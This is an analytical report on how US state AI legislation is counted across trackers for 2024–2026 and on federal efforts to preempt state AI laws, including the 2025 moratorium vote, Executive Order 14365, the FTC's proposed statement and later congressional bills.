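A new law is stronger evidence of a policy change than a declaration, but published totals of the AI laws that American states enacted in 2025 range from 20 to 159. Anyone can look up whether a governor signed a bill, so the totals differ mainly because people disagree about which laws are about AI.

### What trackers include

MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients, uses one of the broadest definitions. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports that state legislators introduced 634 AI bills in 2024 and enacted 99. In 2025 they introduced 1,208 and enacted 144. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* says the firm's tracker combines all of its clients' different definitions of AI, so it covers self-driving cars, facial recognition, committees that study AI, and budget items for AI education.

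Stanford HAI's researchers search the websites of all 50 state legislatures for "artificial intelligence" and count a law if the phrase appears in its final text. Their *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 131 state laws for 2024, and the 2026 edition gives 150 for 2025.

A word search picks up some laws that have little to do with AI. Examples in the 2025 edition include a Massachusetts law that provides $1.26 billion for information technology, of which $25 million is for AI in state government, and a New York law that makes social media companies disclose their terms of service. The search also misses laws that regulate "algorithms" without using the search phrase, so the researchers add laws from MultiState's list.

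Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) has a much narrower scope. The technology policy nonprofit looked for bills that could affect companies developing or using AI. It left out changes to criminal law, most bills on elections, housing and public education, and bills that mention AI only in passing. It found 210 bills in 2025, and 20 of them had become law or passed the legislature by the time it published.

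New York University's Center on Technology Policy has the highest total. Its *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) counted 345 state laws that year on technology of all kinds. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives 159 AI laws for 2025 and lists 37 data center laws separately. The Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, had counted 73 AI laws by late October.

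| Source | Scope | Bills introduced in 2025 | Laws enacted in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brennen | AI laws, without data center laws | Not given | 159 |
| Stanford HAI | Laws containing "artificial intelligence", plus some from MultiState | Not given | 150 |
| MultiState | Anything related to AI, broadly defined | 1,208 | 144 |
| Transparency Coalition | AI laws signed by late October | Nearly 600 | 73 |
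| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private companies | 210 | 20, some awaiting signature |

Other counts differ just as much. The Council of State Governments, an association of state officials, counted only 252 proposed AI measures in 2025, according to Government Technology (2025). For 2024, Built In cites a software trade association's count of 113 enacted laws, between MultiState's 99 and Stanford HAI's 131.

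Trackers also give different counts of bills by topic. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* counts 301 bills on deepfakes alone. The University of Florida Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026) puts only 64 under biometrics and deepfakes combined, and its largest category is governance of the public sector, with 223. The Florida dataset is preliminary, but such a large gap probably also comes from how the researchers defined their categories. A deepfake bill about children, for example, could go under child safety.

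The best tracker depends on the question. A broad count suits someone studying how much attention legislators give AI, but most of MultiState's 144 laws would be irrelevant to a company that wants to know its new legal duties.

### How fast the number of laws grew

Trackers that give similar totals for one year can still disagree about growth. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of enacted state laws grew by:

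MultiState: (144 − 99) ÷ 99 ≈ 45%

Stanford HAI: (150 − 131) ÷ 131 ≈ 15%

Stanford HAI's two figures come from different editions of its report, so they are comparable only if the method stayed the same. A footnote in the 2026 edition suggests the method changed, because it describes counting only laws that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence". But the appendix describes the same two steps as the year before: the word search and the additions from MultiState's list.

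Each edition gives every state's total since 2016, so subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones should give the number of laws passed in 2025. The differences add up to 151, one more than the published 150. This also suggests that the researchers didn't revise the earlier years much, so it is reasonable to compare 131 with 150.

If Stanford HAI's researchers add every law on MultiState's list, their total should equal MultiState's plus any other laws their word search finds. Their total exceeded MultiState's by 32 laws in 2024 but only 6 in 2025. MultiState may have missed more laws in 2024, which would make its 45% growth rate too high. Or Stanford HAI's researchers may have added fewer of MultiState's laws in 2025, which would make their 15% too low. The number of laws rose in both counts, but neither growth rate is precise.

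### Legislative calendars

Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years. They could pass AI laws in 2025 but had no regular session in 2024, so comparing the two years is misleading.

Stanford HAI's state totals show how much this matters. In 2025, Texas enacted 12 AI laws, North Dakota 9, Montana 8 and Nevada 2, for a total of 31. Without them, the national figure for 2025 would be:

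150 − 31 = 119

That is about 9% lower than the 131 passed in 2024. By this count, the states whose legislatures meet every year passed fewer AI laws in 2025, and the whole national increase came from four states whose legislatures did not meet in 2024. MultiState's total would probably still show an increase without those four states. Removing 31 laws from it would leave 113, 14% more than in 2024, though MultiState may not count exactly the same laws in those states.

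Comparing odd-numbered years avoids the problem. Stanford HAI counted 49 state laws in 2023 and 150 in 2025, and every legislature met in both years. This tripling is much better evidence of a lasting increase than the change from 2024 to 2025.

### More bills, but a smaller share enacted

Legislators introduced nearly twice as many AI bills in 2025 as in 2024 but didn't enact nearly twice as many laws. By MultiState's figures, the share of introduced bills that became law was:

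2024: 99 ÷ 634 ≈ 15.6%

2025: 144 ÷ 1,208 ≈ 11.9%

If the share of bills enacted had stayed at 15.6%, states would have enacted about 189 laws in 2025. Counting bills therefore overstates how fast policy changed. Some legislators introduce bills to please a campaign group or get a local headline, with little hope of passing them.

The calendar affects this measure too, so the lower rate doesn't show that legislatures became more hostile to AI regulation. Most states have two-year sessions that start in odd-numbered years. In 23 of them, a bill that had not passed in 2025 could carry over to 2026, so many of the 1,208 bills were still pending at the end of the year. To measure success fairly, a researcher would have to follow each bill to the end of its session.

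Duplicate bills also lower the enactment rate. In New York and several other states, members often introduce the same proposal in both chambers. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) explains that the firm counts each New York pair as two bills at introduction but as one law at signing. Even if every such proposal passed, the enactment rate for those pairs would be 50%. Because duplicates lower the rate in both years, they explain the decline only if they became more common.

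The subject of a bill matters more than either of these details. States enacted 68 of the 301 deepfake bills that MultiState counted in 2025 (about 23%), compared with 9 of 83 bills on AI in health care (11%). For all subjects other than deepfakes, the rate was roughly 8%. Few legislators want to defend fake sexual images of real people, and banning them costs most companies little. Bills that would impose costs on an organized industry are harder to pass.

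Even 11.9% isn't low by the standards of state legislatures, where, according to MultiState, fewer than 15% of bills become law on average.

### Counting partway through a year

States had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, according to Brennen. That was about 10% fewer than the 121 that Brennen's center had counted by the same date in 2025. Comparing the 109 with the 159 laws enacted in all of 2025 would overstate the fall, at 31%, because it sets six months against twelve.

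Doubling a mid-year total doesn't give a reliable annual figure either, because most legislatures finish by the summer. In 2025, about 76% of the year's laws had passed by 1 July. If 2026 followed the same pattern, it would end with about 143 laws. This estimate depends heavily on California, whose governor signs many bills in September and October. SB 53, for example, was too late for a mid-year count in 2025.

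The four states whose legislatures meet only in odd-numbered years also complicate this comparison. If about 31 of the laws in Brennen's total for the first half of 2025 came from those states, the other 46 enacted about 90 in that period and 109 in the first half of 2026, an increase of about a fifth. This estimate is rough because it combines two trackers, but the apparent slowdown could easily be an increase.

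Brennen also found that only 29 states had enacted an AI law by July 2026, down from 39 a year earlier, and suggested that federal pressure may have contributed. The legislative calendar probably accounts for four states of that ten-state drop. Of the 21 states without a new AI law, ten, including California, were still in session. Federal pressure may have discouraged some of the others, but the count alone isn't enough to separate that effect from ordinary variation between years.

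### A few active states

National totals also don't show how much states differ. California enacted 20 AI laws in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count, and Texas and New York enacted 22 between them. The three states accounted for 28% of the year's total. Since 2016 California has enacted 62, more than twice as many as any other state, while Missouri and Rhode Island have enacted none.

Even the ranking of states depends on who counts and when. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* reports that Texas had passed the most AI legislation in 2025. The researchers may have compiled their data before California's governor acted on the state's bills that autumn.

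Some of the differences between states' counts come from how legislators divide their proposals into bills. A state that puts a dozen AI provisions into one omnibus bill has one AI law, while a state that passes each provision separately has twelve, even if their rules are identical. California's 20 laws include separate ones on companion chatbots, labels for AI-generated content and frontier models, so part of its lead may come from splitting its rules across several laws.

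The number of laws is also a poor guide to how many people or companies they affect. Many leading AI developers are based in California, and a requirement the state imposes on them can change products sold everywhere. An equally strict law in a small state might affect very few developers.

### What the laws require

MultiState is unusually useful here because it sorted the 144 laws of 2025 by what they do:

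| Type of law | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrictions on deepfakes | 67 | 47% |
| Specific duties for private developers or users of AI | 28 | 19% |
| No mandate, such as a study committee | 27 | 19% |
| Duties for public bodies only | 22 | 15% |

Of the 144 AI laws that states passed, only about one in five put specific duties on companies that build AI systems or use them in their business. Most of the laws punish individuals for misusing AI, set rules for government agencies' use of it, or require nothing.

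Even the laws that impose duties on companies are mostly narrow. MultiState listed 26 of them in November 2025, before the last bills of the year became law, and 21 applied only to a particular product or industry. Five concerned the use of AI in health care. Maryland, for example, restricted how health insurers use AI to decide whether to pay for treatment. MultiState counts California's safety law for large AI developers, SB 53, as one law, and does the same for an Oregon law that stops AI systems from using nursing titles.

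The 19% is probably a slight underestimate, because some laws fit more than one category. A Texas law gives websites 72 hours to remove sexual deepfakes after a reasonable request. This is a duty for private companies, but MultiState classes the law as a deepfake law and leaves it off the list of 26. The list does include a Utah law that only kept existing disclosure rules in force for longer. Laws with broad duties for industry would still be a small minority if a few such laws were reclassified.

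The Future of Privacy Forum's count supports this conclusion. The Forum started from a much smaller set of bills than MultiState but found 20 laws relevant to private companies, fairly close to MultiState's 28.

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025), 160 of the 210 bills the organization tracked (76.2%) would put obligations on industry. This percentage can't be applied to all AI bills, because the organization selected bills for their relevance to companies. The same 160 bills would be 13% of the 1,208 on MultiState's broader list.

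The typical duty also became lighter in 2025, even though there were more laws. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, then delayed it and later scaled it back. No state enacted a comparable law in 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that legislators moved from requirements such as impact assessments toward disclosure. Telling a customer that a chatbot isn't human costs a company much less than assessing a hiring system for bias every year. Eight of the new measures the Forum studied make companies tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or when one has made a decision about them.

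### Laws that limit regulation

Some AI laws make regulation harder. Montana's SB 212, which the governor signed in April 2025, protects a "right to compute", which lets people and businesses own and use computing resources, including AI tools, for lawful purposes. Any restriction Montana's government places on that use must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This resembles the strictest test that American courts apply to laws that limit constitutional rights. A future rule on AI in Montana could therefore fail in court even if most legislators considered it sensible.

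MultiState's definition explicitly includes "right to compute" bills, so laws that protect AI from regulation and laws that regulate it both raise the total. A researcher who used the total to measure demand for regulation would wrongly count Montana's right-to-compute law as evidence of that demand.

But SB 212 also requires those who use AI to control critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, to have a risk management policy and a way for people to override the AI. The Future of Privacy Forum cites the law both as a rule for critical infrastructure and as a measure to promote innovation, while MultiState left it off its list of laws with duties for private companies. Classifying each law as a whole is therefore not enough, and a researcher may need to record the direction of each provision.

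Other laws loosen the rules less dramatically. In 2025, Texas and Delaware created regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test AI products under supervision with some rules relaxed. A law that weakens or postpones an earlier one can also add to a count of enacted laws, unless the tracker excludes it. The Future of Privacy Forum leaves out laws that only change an earlier law's effective date.

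### Bills in Congress

Congress turns a much smaller share of its AI bills into law than the states do. Stanford HAI's 2025 edition counts 171 AI bills in Congress in 2023 and 221 in 2024, almost three times as many as in 2022. Only four passed both chambers in 2024, about 1.8% of the number introduced that year. MultiState counted 107 bills for 2024, fewer than half as many as Stanford HAI.

The small number of laws somewhat understates what Congress did. Members often attach AI measures to large bills that must pass, especially the annual defense policy act. Stanford HAI counts that act as one law, although it can contain several measures that members first proposed as separate bills.

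A single law can also be significant. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a report. So Congress created a binding duty related to AI even as federal policy turned toward deregulation. Like many of the state laws, the act targets a specific misuse and does not regulate the development of AI models.

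### Federal rules before and after the policy reversal

Stanford HAI also counts federal rules related to AI, by searching for "artificial intelligence" in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The total rose from 25 in 2023 to 59 in 2024 and was 58 in 2025. The count doesn't measure the direction of policy. It was nearly the same in Biden's last year and Trump's first, although Trump reversed Biden's approach to AI within days of taking office.

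The count does not show the reversal because it includes any rule or order that mentions AI, whatever the document does. Trump's January 2025 order to remove barriers to AI meets the search criteria, as Biden's order did. The 2025 total also includes a rule that Biden's Commerce Department issued in January and Trump's officials rescinded in May. The rule was meant to control exports of advanced chips and of some AI models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

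The total number of rules held steady from 2024 to 2025, but the president's office issued many more and other agencies issued fewer. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued the most, 14, and 42 agencies issued at least one. In 2025 the Executive Office of the President issued 28, nearly half of the total, compared with at most seven the year before. Health regulators usually write detailed rules for particular products or payments, while the president's office mostly issues orders to other agencies.

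Some of these documents impose no new duties. In a 2024 statement on campaign fraud, for example, the Federal Election Commission explained that the existing law against misrepresentation applies whatever technology someone uses, so it didn't need a separate rule for AI. The statement adds as much to the total as a new ban would.

### Comparing countries

Stanford HAI's 2026 edition counts the national AI laws passed by G20 countries. From 2016 to 2025, the United States passed the most, with 25, followed by South Korea with 17, France and Japan with 10 each, and Italy with 9. Britain passed six, Germany and Russia five each, and China one. These figures exclude US state laws.

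Stanford HAI built the series with Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy. An AI agent searches legislative websites in each country's language for terms such as "machine learning" and "algorithm". A language model then classifies the documents by whether they are relevant and whether they are laws, and Stanford HAI's researchers check the results. Searching for several terms should catch laws that a single phrase would miss. However, the model's mistakes could vary by language and legal system, and checking the documents it selected won't necessarily reveal the laws it missed.

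The ranking is a poor guide to how strictly countries regulate AI. The United States comes first although it has no general AI law. China comes near the bottom despite its binding rules on algorithms, deepfakes and labels, probably because government agencies issued those rules and the series counts acts of the legislature. The EU isn't on the list of countries, so the AI Act doesn't seem to be counted for any country, even though it binds companies in France, Germany and Italy. Japan's 2025 law, which imposes hardly any duties, counts the same as South Korea's AI Basic Act, which provides for fines.

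Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) republishes the series with two warnings. Each law counts once even if it contains several AI provisions, so the total may understate how much policy a country has made. One broad law can also have more impact than many narrow ones.

The new series also can't be treated as a continuation of the one in the 2025 edition, which covered 116 countries and territories and used a simple search for "artificial intelligence". The United States had 27 laws through 2024 in that edition but has 25 through 2025 in the new one, and a cumulative total can't normally fall. The totals changed more for Russia (from 20 to 5), China (from 4 to 1) and Japan (from 4 to 10).

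Joining the two series would wrongly suggest that the number of new AI laws fell sharply, because the earlier edition counted 40 worldwide in 2024, while the later one counted 11 in the G20 in 2025. The second figure leaves out most of the countries in the first. Belgium and Portugal, for example, passed five AI laws each in 2024, more than any other country except Russia, but neither is a G20 member in its own right.

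## The attempt to block state AI laws: votes, orders and lawsuits

In 2025, as state legislators passed a record number of AI laws, Republican leaders in Congress and President Trump tried to block such laws. They put a moratorium into a budget bill and sought another in the annual defense bill. Both attempts failed, and Trump then signed an executive order. More proposals followed in 2026, but the main federal actions against state laws since those attempts failed have been that order, a framework and a proposed agency statement. None of them is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

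These attempts show more clearly than speeches what federal politicians want, because their sponsors had to specify which state laws they would block and what would replace them. The best-known result, a 99–1 Senate vote, is also the easiest to misread.

### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, mostly about taxes and spending, by 215 votes to 214. One provision barred states and local governments from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. States could keep laws that made AI easier to deploy, rules that treated AI like comparable technology, and criminal penalties. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

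The House vote is a poor measure of support for the moratorium, because members had to accept or reject the whole bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, said afterward that she hadn't known about the provision and would have voted no because of it. The bill passed by one vote, so her no would have defeated it.

In the Senate, Republicans planned to pass the bill through reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills that needs only a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Byrd Rule excludes provisions that are mainly about other policies from such bills, and a ban on state laws is hard to present as budget policy. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" on AI regulation to qualify for additional funds from BEAD, a federal program that extends high-speed internet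 to places without it. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy, a blog from the law firm Covington.

Cruz's office said the condition applied only to $500 million in new money. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said it put the program's full $42 billion at risk. The amount mattered because a state could easily turn down a small new grant but not money it already expected for rural broadband.

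The opposition crossed party lines and included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried that the pause would block state laws on children's safety and privacy. Her state has a large music industry and a 2024 law against AI imitations of performers' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that shortened the pause to five years and exempted some state laws, including those on child safety and the use of people's voices and likenesses. But the exempted laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics thought companies could use that phrase to challenge the laws Blackburn wanted to protect.

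Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day after announcing it. She said Congress shouldn't block state protections until it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy. With Cantwell, Democrat Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins, she then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed it 99–1 early on 1 July, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments. The House accepted the Senate's version of the bill two days later, so its leaders evidently cared more about the rest of the bill than the moratorium.

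### What the 99–1 vote measures

A lopsided vote can follow a close contest. The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats and allied independents. If all 47 opposed the moratorium, only four Republicans had to join them to form a majority:

47 + 4 = 51

When Blackburn abandoned the compromise, the amendment's supporters probably had those votes. The remaining Republicans could no longer save the provision, and voting to keep it would have given a future opponent material for an ad about deepfakes or children's safety. They had good reason to vote with the winning side whatever they thought of the policy. In a close vote, anywhere from about 51 to 99 senators might therefore have opposed the moratorium.

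Cruz is the clearest example, because he voted to remove his own plan but was again supporting a moratorium by December, according to S&P Global (2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was the only senator who voted to keep the plan. He had announced two days earlier that he wouldn't run again, which may have made an unpopular vote easier.

The senators who led the opposition didn't all want the same thing. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell praised state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. She also welcomed the chance to write a federal framework that would speed up American leadership in AI. Blackburn objected to blocking the states before Congress had acted. Many Republican governors objected to Washington taking away a state power, but that doesn't mean they planned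 to use it.

The amendment also created no rules. It left state and federal law as they were, so a senator who thought the existing rules were sufficient, or even too strict, could support it. For that reason, the result shouldn't be counted as 99 votes for AI regulation. It shows that almost no senator wanted to be on record defending this particular ban, which came with no federal rules and put broadband money at risk.

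The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, described the vote in *ALERT* (November 2025) as a "stunning 99-1 defeat" for those companies and said the new proposal faced near-universal opposition. That overstates what the vote measured, though the group was right that a second attempt would fail.

### The defense bill

On 17 November 2025, House majority leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders wanted to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, according to StateScoop. Trump endorsed preemption on social media the next day, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a paper from the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

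Congress passes the defense bill every year, but not through reconciliation, so the bill needed 60 votes to advance in the Senate and therefore some Democratic support. In a letter released on 20 November, Senator Markey cited the 99–1 vote and urged Democratic senators to oppose the whole bill (Office of Senator Markey, 2025).

Republican leaders dropped the provision in early December (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). They had the president's support and a bill that members were reluctant to defeat, so this failure may be better evidence than the July vote that a ban couldn't pass. There was no roll call, however, so a researcher who looked only at recorded votes would miss it.

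### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025, within days of the failure in Congress. In the text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he gave three reasons for acting against state laws. He said that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for new companies, that some states make developers build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws regulate business beyond the state's borders.

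The order consists mainly of instructions to federal officials:

| Task | Official or agency | Deadline | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set up a task force that does nothing but challenge state AI laws | Attorney general | 10 January 2026 | The Justice Department sued over Colorado's law |
| Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | Deadline missed |
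| Make states with onerous laws ineligible for leftover broadband money | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | States still lacked full guidance on using the money on 30 September |
| Explain when the ban on deceptive business practices overrides state law | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 11 March 2026 | Proposed statement on 1 July |
| Consider a national disclosure standard | Federal Communications Commission | 90 days after the Commerce list identifies state laws | Had to wait for the list |
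| Recommend a federal law | White House advisers | None | Framework on 20 March |

In late April, *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reported that agencies had neither completed nor publicly announced three of the steps due on 11 March. The delay suggests that choosing which state laws to attack was harder than condemning them in general. The Commerce Department would have to explain why each law on its list was onerous, and states could use that explanation in court. The department would also have to decide what to do about Republican states with AI laws.

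The order's exemptions appear only in the section on the proposed federal law. There, Trump told his advisers not to recommend preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers, or the state's own purchase and use of AI. He put no such limit on the Commerce Department's list or on the task force, which could legally sue over a child safety law, though the administration may not have wanted to. Law firms and news reports sometimes describe the exemptions too broadly. For example, ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) states that child safety protections are explicitly carved out of the federal preemption efforts.

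#### The condition on funding

The broadband condition revived the idea behind Cruz's moratorium, this time without a vote. The administration had cut the cost of BEAD's network-building plans, and states hoped to spend the leftover "non-deployment" money on other things. Trump also told agencies to consider similar conditions for their discretionary grants. A state that already had an AI law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it received the grant, even if no court had found the law invalid.

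Congress can attach conditions to federal money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. But the condition must be clear and relate to the purpose of the money. Congress also has to authorize it, since a president can't add conditions at will to money that Congress has already appropriated.

Trump relied on the BEAD statute's provisions on approving states' plans and uses of funds, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The argument is that officials who can approve or reject spending can also consider whether a state's AI laws would undermine the program. The order requires the Commerce Department to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband projects, probably so that its lawyers can argue that the condition is related to the program's purpose. The strongest counterargument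 is that Congress considered almost the same condition five months earlier and removed it 99–1. Courts are cautious about drawing conclusions from rejected proposals, but this statute's text contains very little to counter that history.

About $20 billion was at stake. At a House hearing on 30 June 2026, Arielle Roth, head of the agency that runs BEAD, promised guidance that summer (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). On 4 September the agency said that more guidance wasn't coming soon (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). States were still waiting at the end of the month, when senators pressed for an answer (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

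This uncertainty could discourage state legislators even if the condition is illegal. A legislator considering an AI bill can't know whether it would cost the state millions of dollars, and suing for the money could take years. The White House also put direct political pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*. If such pressure stops a legislator from introducing a bill, there is hardly any sign of it in the data.

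### Whether the legal theories could work

The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties, but not executive orders, supreme over state law. Trump could tell federal lawyers to challenge a state law, but the state could keep enforcing it until a judge or Congress intervened.

LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, expected the task force to rely on the dormant commerce clause and on preemption by existing federal regulations. The dormant commerce clause is a limit on state laws that courts have long inferred from Congress's constitutional power over commerce between the states, and it applies even when Congress hasn't acted. A state normally can't discriminate against businesses from other states. Courts can also strike down a law that treats all businesses equally if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

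The administration has a reasonable point about that burden. Developers usually train a model once and offer it across the country, and making a separate version for each state could be extremely expensive. A California rule on training models may therefore change the models people use in Ohio, even though Ohioans can't vote for California's legislators.

But the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It let stand California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Several justices doubted that judges could sensibly weigh economic costs against a state's moral aims. Discrimination against out-of-state companies is also hard to show in a law such as California's SB 53, since many of the companies that bear its costs are Californian.

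Existing federal regulations are also a weak basis for preemption, because the administration had spent 2025 removing federal restrictions on AI, which left fewer rules for state laws to conflict with. A deliberate federal decision to leave something unregulated can sometimes override state law too, but a court would usually look for a statute that let an agency make that decision.

Trump also asked the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information. A First Amendment challenge may be more promising because it doesn't need a conflicting federal rule. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handle categories of content such as hate speech. Many newer state AI laws also rely on disclosure. However, a broad victory would cause problems for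 supporters of a national standard, because the First Amendment also limits Congress and a federal law requiring the same disclosures might fail too.

#### The FTC's argument

The FTC voted 2–0 on 1 July 2026 to ask for comments on its policy statement. Trump had removed both Democratic commissioners in March 2025, so the vote wasn't a sign of bipartisan agreement. According to the FTC, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

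Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Federal law bans deceptive business practices. AI companies state or imply that their systems try to give users accurate answers. If a state holds a developer liable for discriminatory results, the developer may alter its model's answers to avoid lawsuits. This misleads users who don't know about it, which breaks federal law. A state law that requires such deception therefore conflicts with federal law, which overrides it.

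The weak step in the argument is the assumption that users won't know the developer has adjusted the system. If the developer clearly tells them it did so to comply with discrimination law, it can obey both laws. The FTC accepts that truthful disclosure can prevent liability, though it warns that a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough. State rules on transparency or risk management are even harder to challenge, since they often don't require any change in a model's answers.

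The law firm also describes a subtler version of the FTC's case, in which the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. The FTC might show that Colorado's law pushes developers toward changes they can't fully explain to users. It would need evidence of what developers actually do, and would have to convince a court that the ban on deception was meant to protect this kind of accuracy.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued in its comments that the commission can't preempt state AI laws that Congress has left alone. It also objected that the policy would have a government agency judge whether an AI system's answers are accurate enough, which EFF considers a violation of free speech. A policy statement doesn't bind courts, and since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. The statement was still a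 proposal in late November.

Federal lawsuits may affect state policy before any judge decides these questions. Colorado replaced its law with a lighter one in May 2026, while suits against the original were pending.

### From a ban to a federal standard

In its framework of 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, criticized the framework the same day for offering little protection. Some of Trump's allies wanted a federal law to keep certain protections. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank that supports Trump, distinguished child safety and transparency from what it called Colorado-style ideological mandates.

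Blackburn had meanwhile written her own bill, which combined preemption with tough national rules. The Office of Senator Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes regular risk assessments and a duty of care that would make developers prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users. State attorneys general and private individuals could sue over defective designs or missing warnings, according to Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. These duties would be stricter than those in most state AI laws passed in 2025. The bill helps explain Blackburn's July vote. She opposed a ban on state laws without federal rules, but she did not oppose preemption in every case.

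On 4 June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the first major bipartisan proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use and deploy them. Roll Call reports that a document from Trahan's office listed a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks among the laws the draft would preempt.

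In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Fines could reach $1 million a day, or $365 million over a full year. That is nearly three-quarters of yearly revenue for a company just above the threshold, though the largest developers could afford it. Even one day's maximum fine is about 50 times the largest fine allowed under South Korea's AI Basic Act.

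Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could enforce the new federal duties. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* instead reports that the draft would not override the state laws. The two accounts may describe the same outcome, in which similar duties would continue as federal law. But a state could no longer strengthen those duties on its own, and the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

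Safety groups objected immediately. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a leading House Democrat undercut the plan within a week, and that the party was divided between compromising with Republicans and seeking much broader regulation.

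The sponsors narrowed the preemption when they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. The bill would block new substantive state obligations on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for AI deployers and users, protections for minors, and control of their own purchasing. Developers' duties would vary with their size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, saying that only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models would be covered.

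On 19 November, 16 days after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan called for floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws survive.

| Proposal | State rules it would block | Federal duties for developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most rules specific to AI, for ten years | None |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Fewer rules, for five years, in states that wanted the money | None |
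| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Rules on developing models, for three years | Public risk plans, with fines |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers in three areas | Transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Trahan's proposal, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | Those of a revised FRONTIER Act |

In eighteen months, the leading proposal in the House went from suspending nearly all state AI rules without replacing them to setting a federal minimum that states could exceed. This doesn't necessarily mean that many politicians changed their minds. A year before her latest proposal, Trahan called the defense-bill ban a "regressive, unconstitutional, and widely condemned AI policy", Common Dreams reported. Her June draft was a concession made when Republicans controlled Congress, and her November position probably reflects both her stronger bargaining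 power and the criticism she had received.

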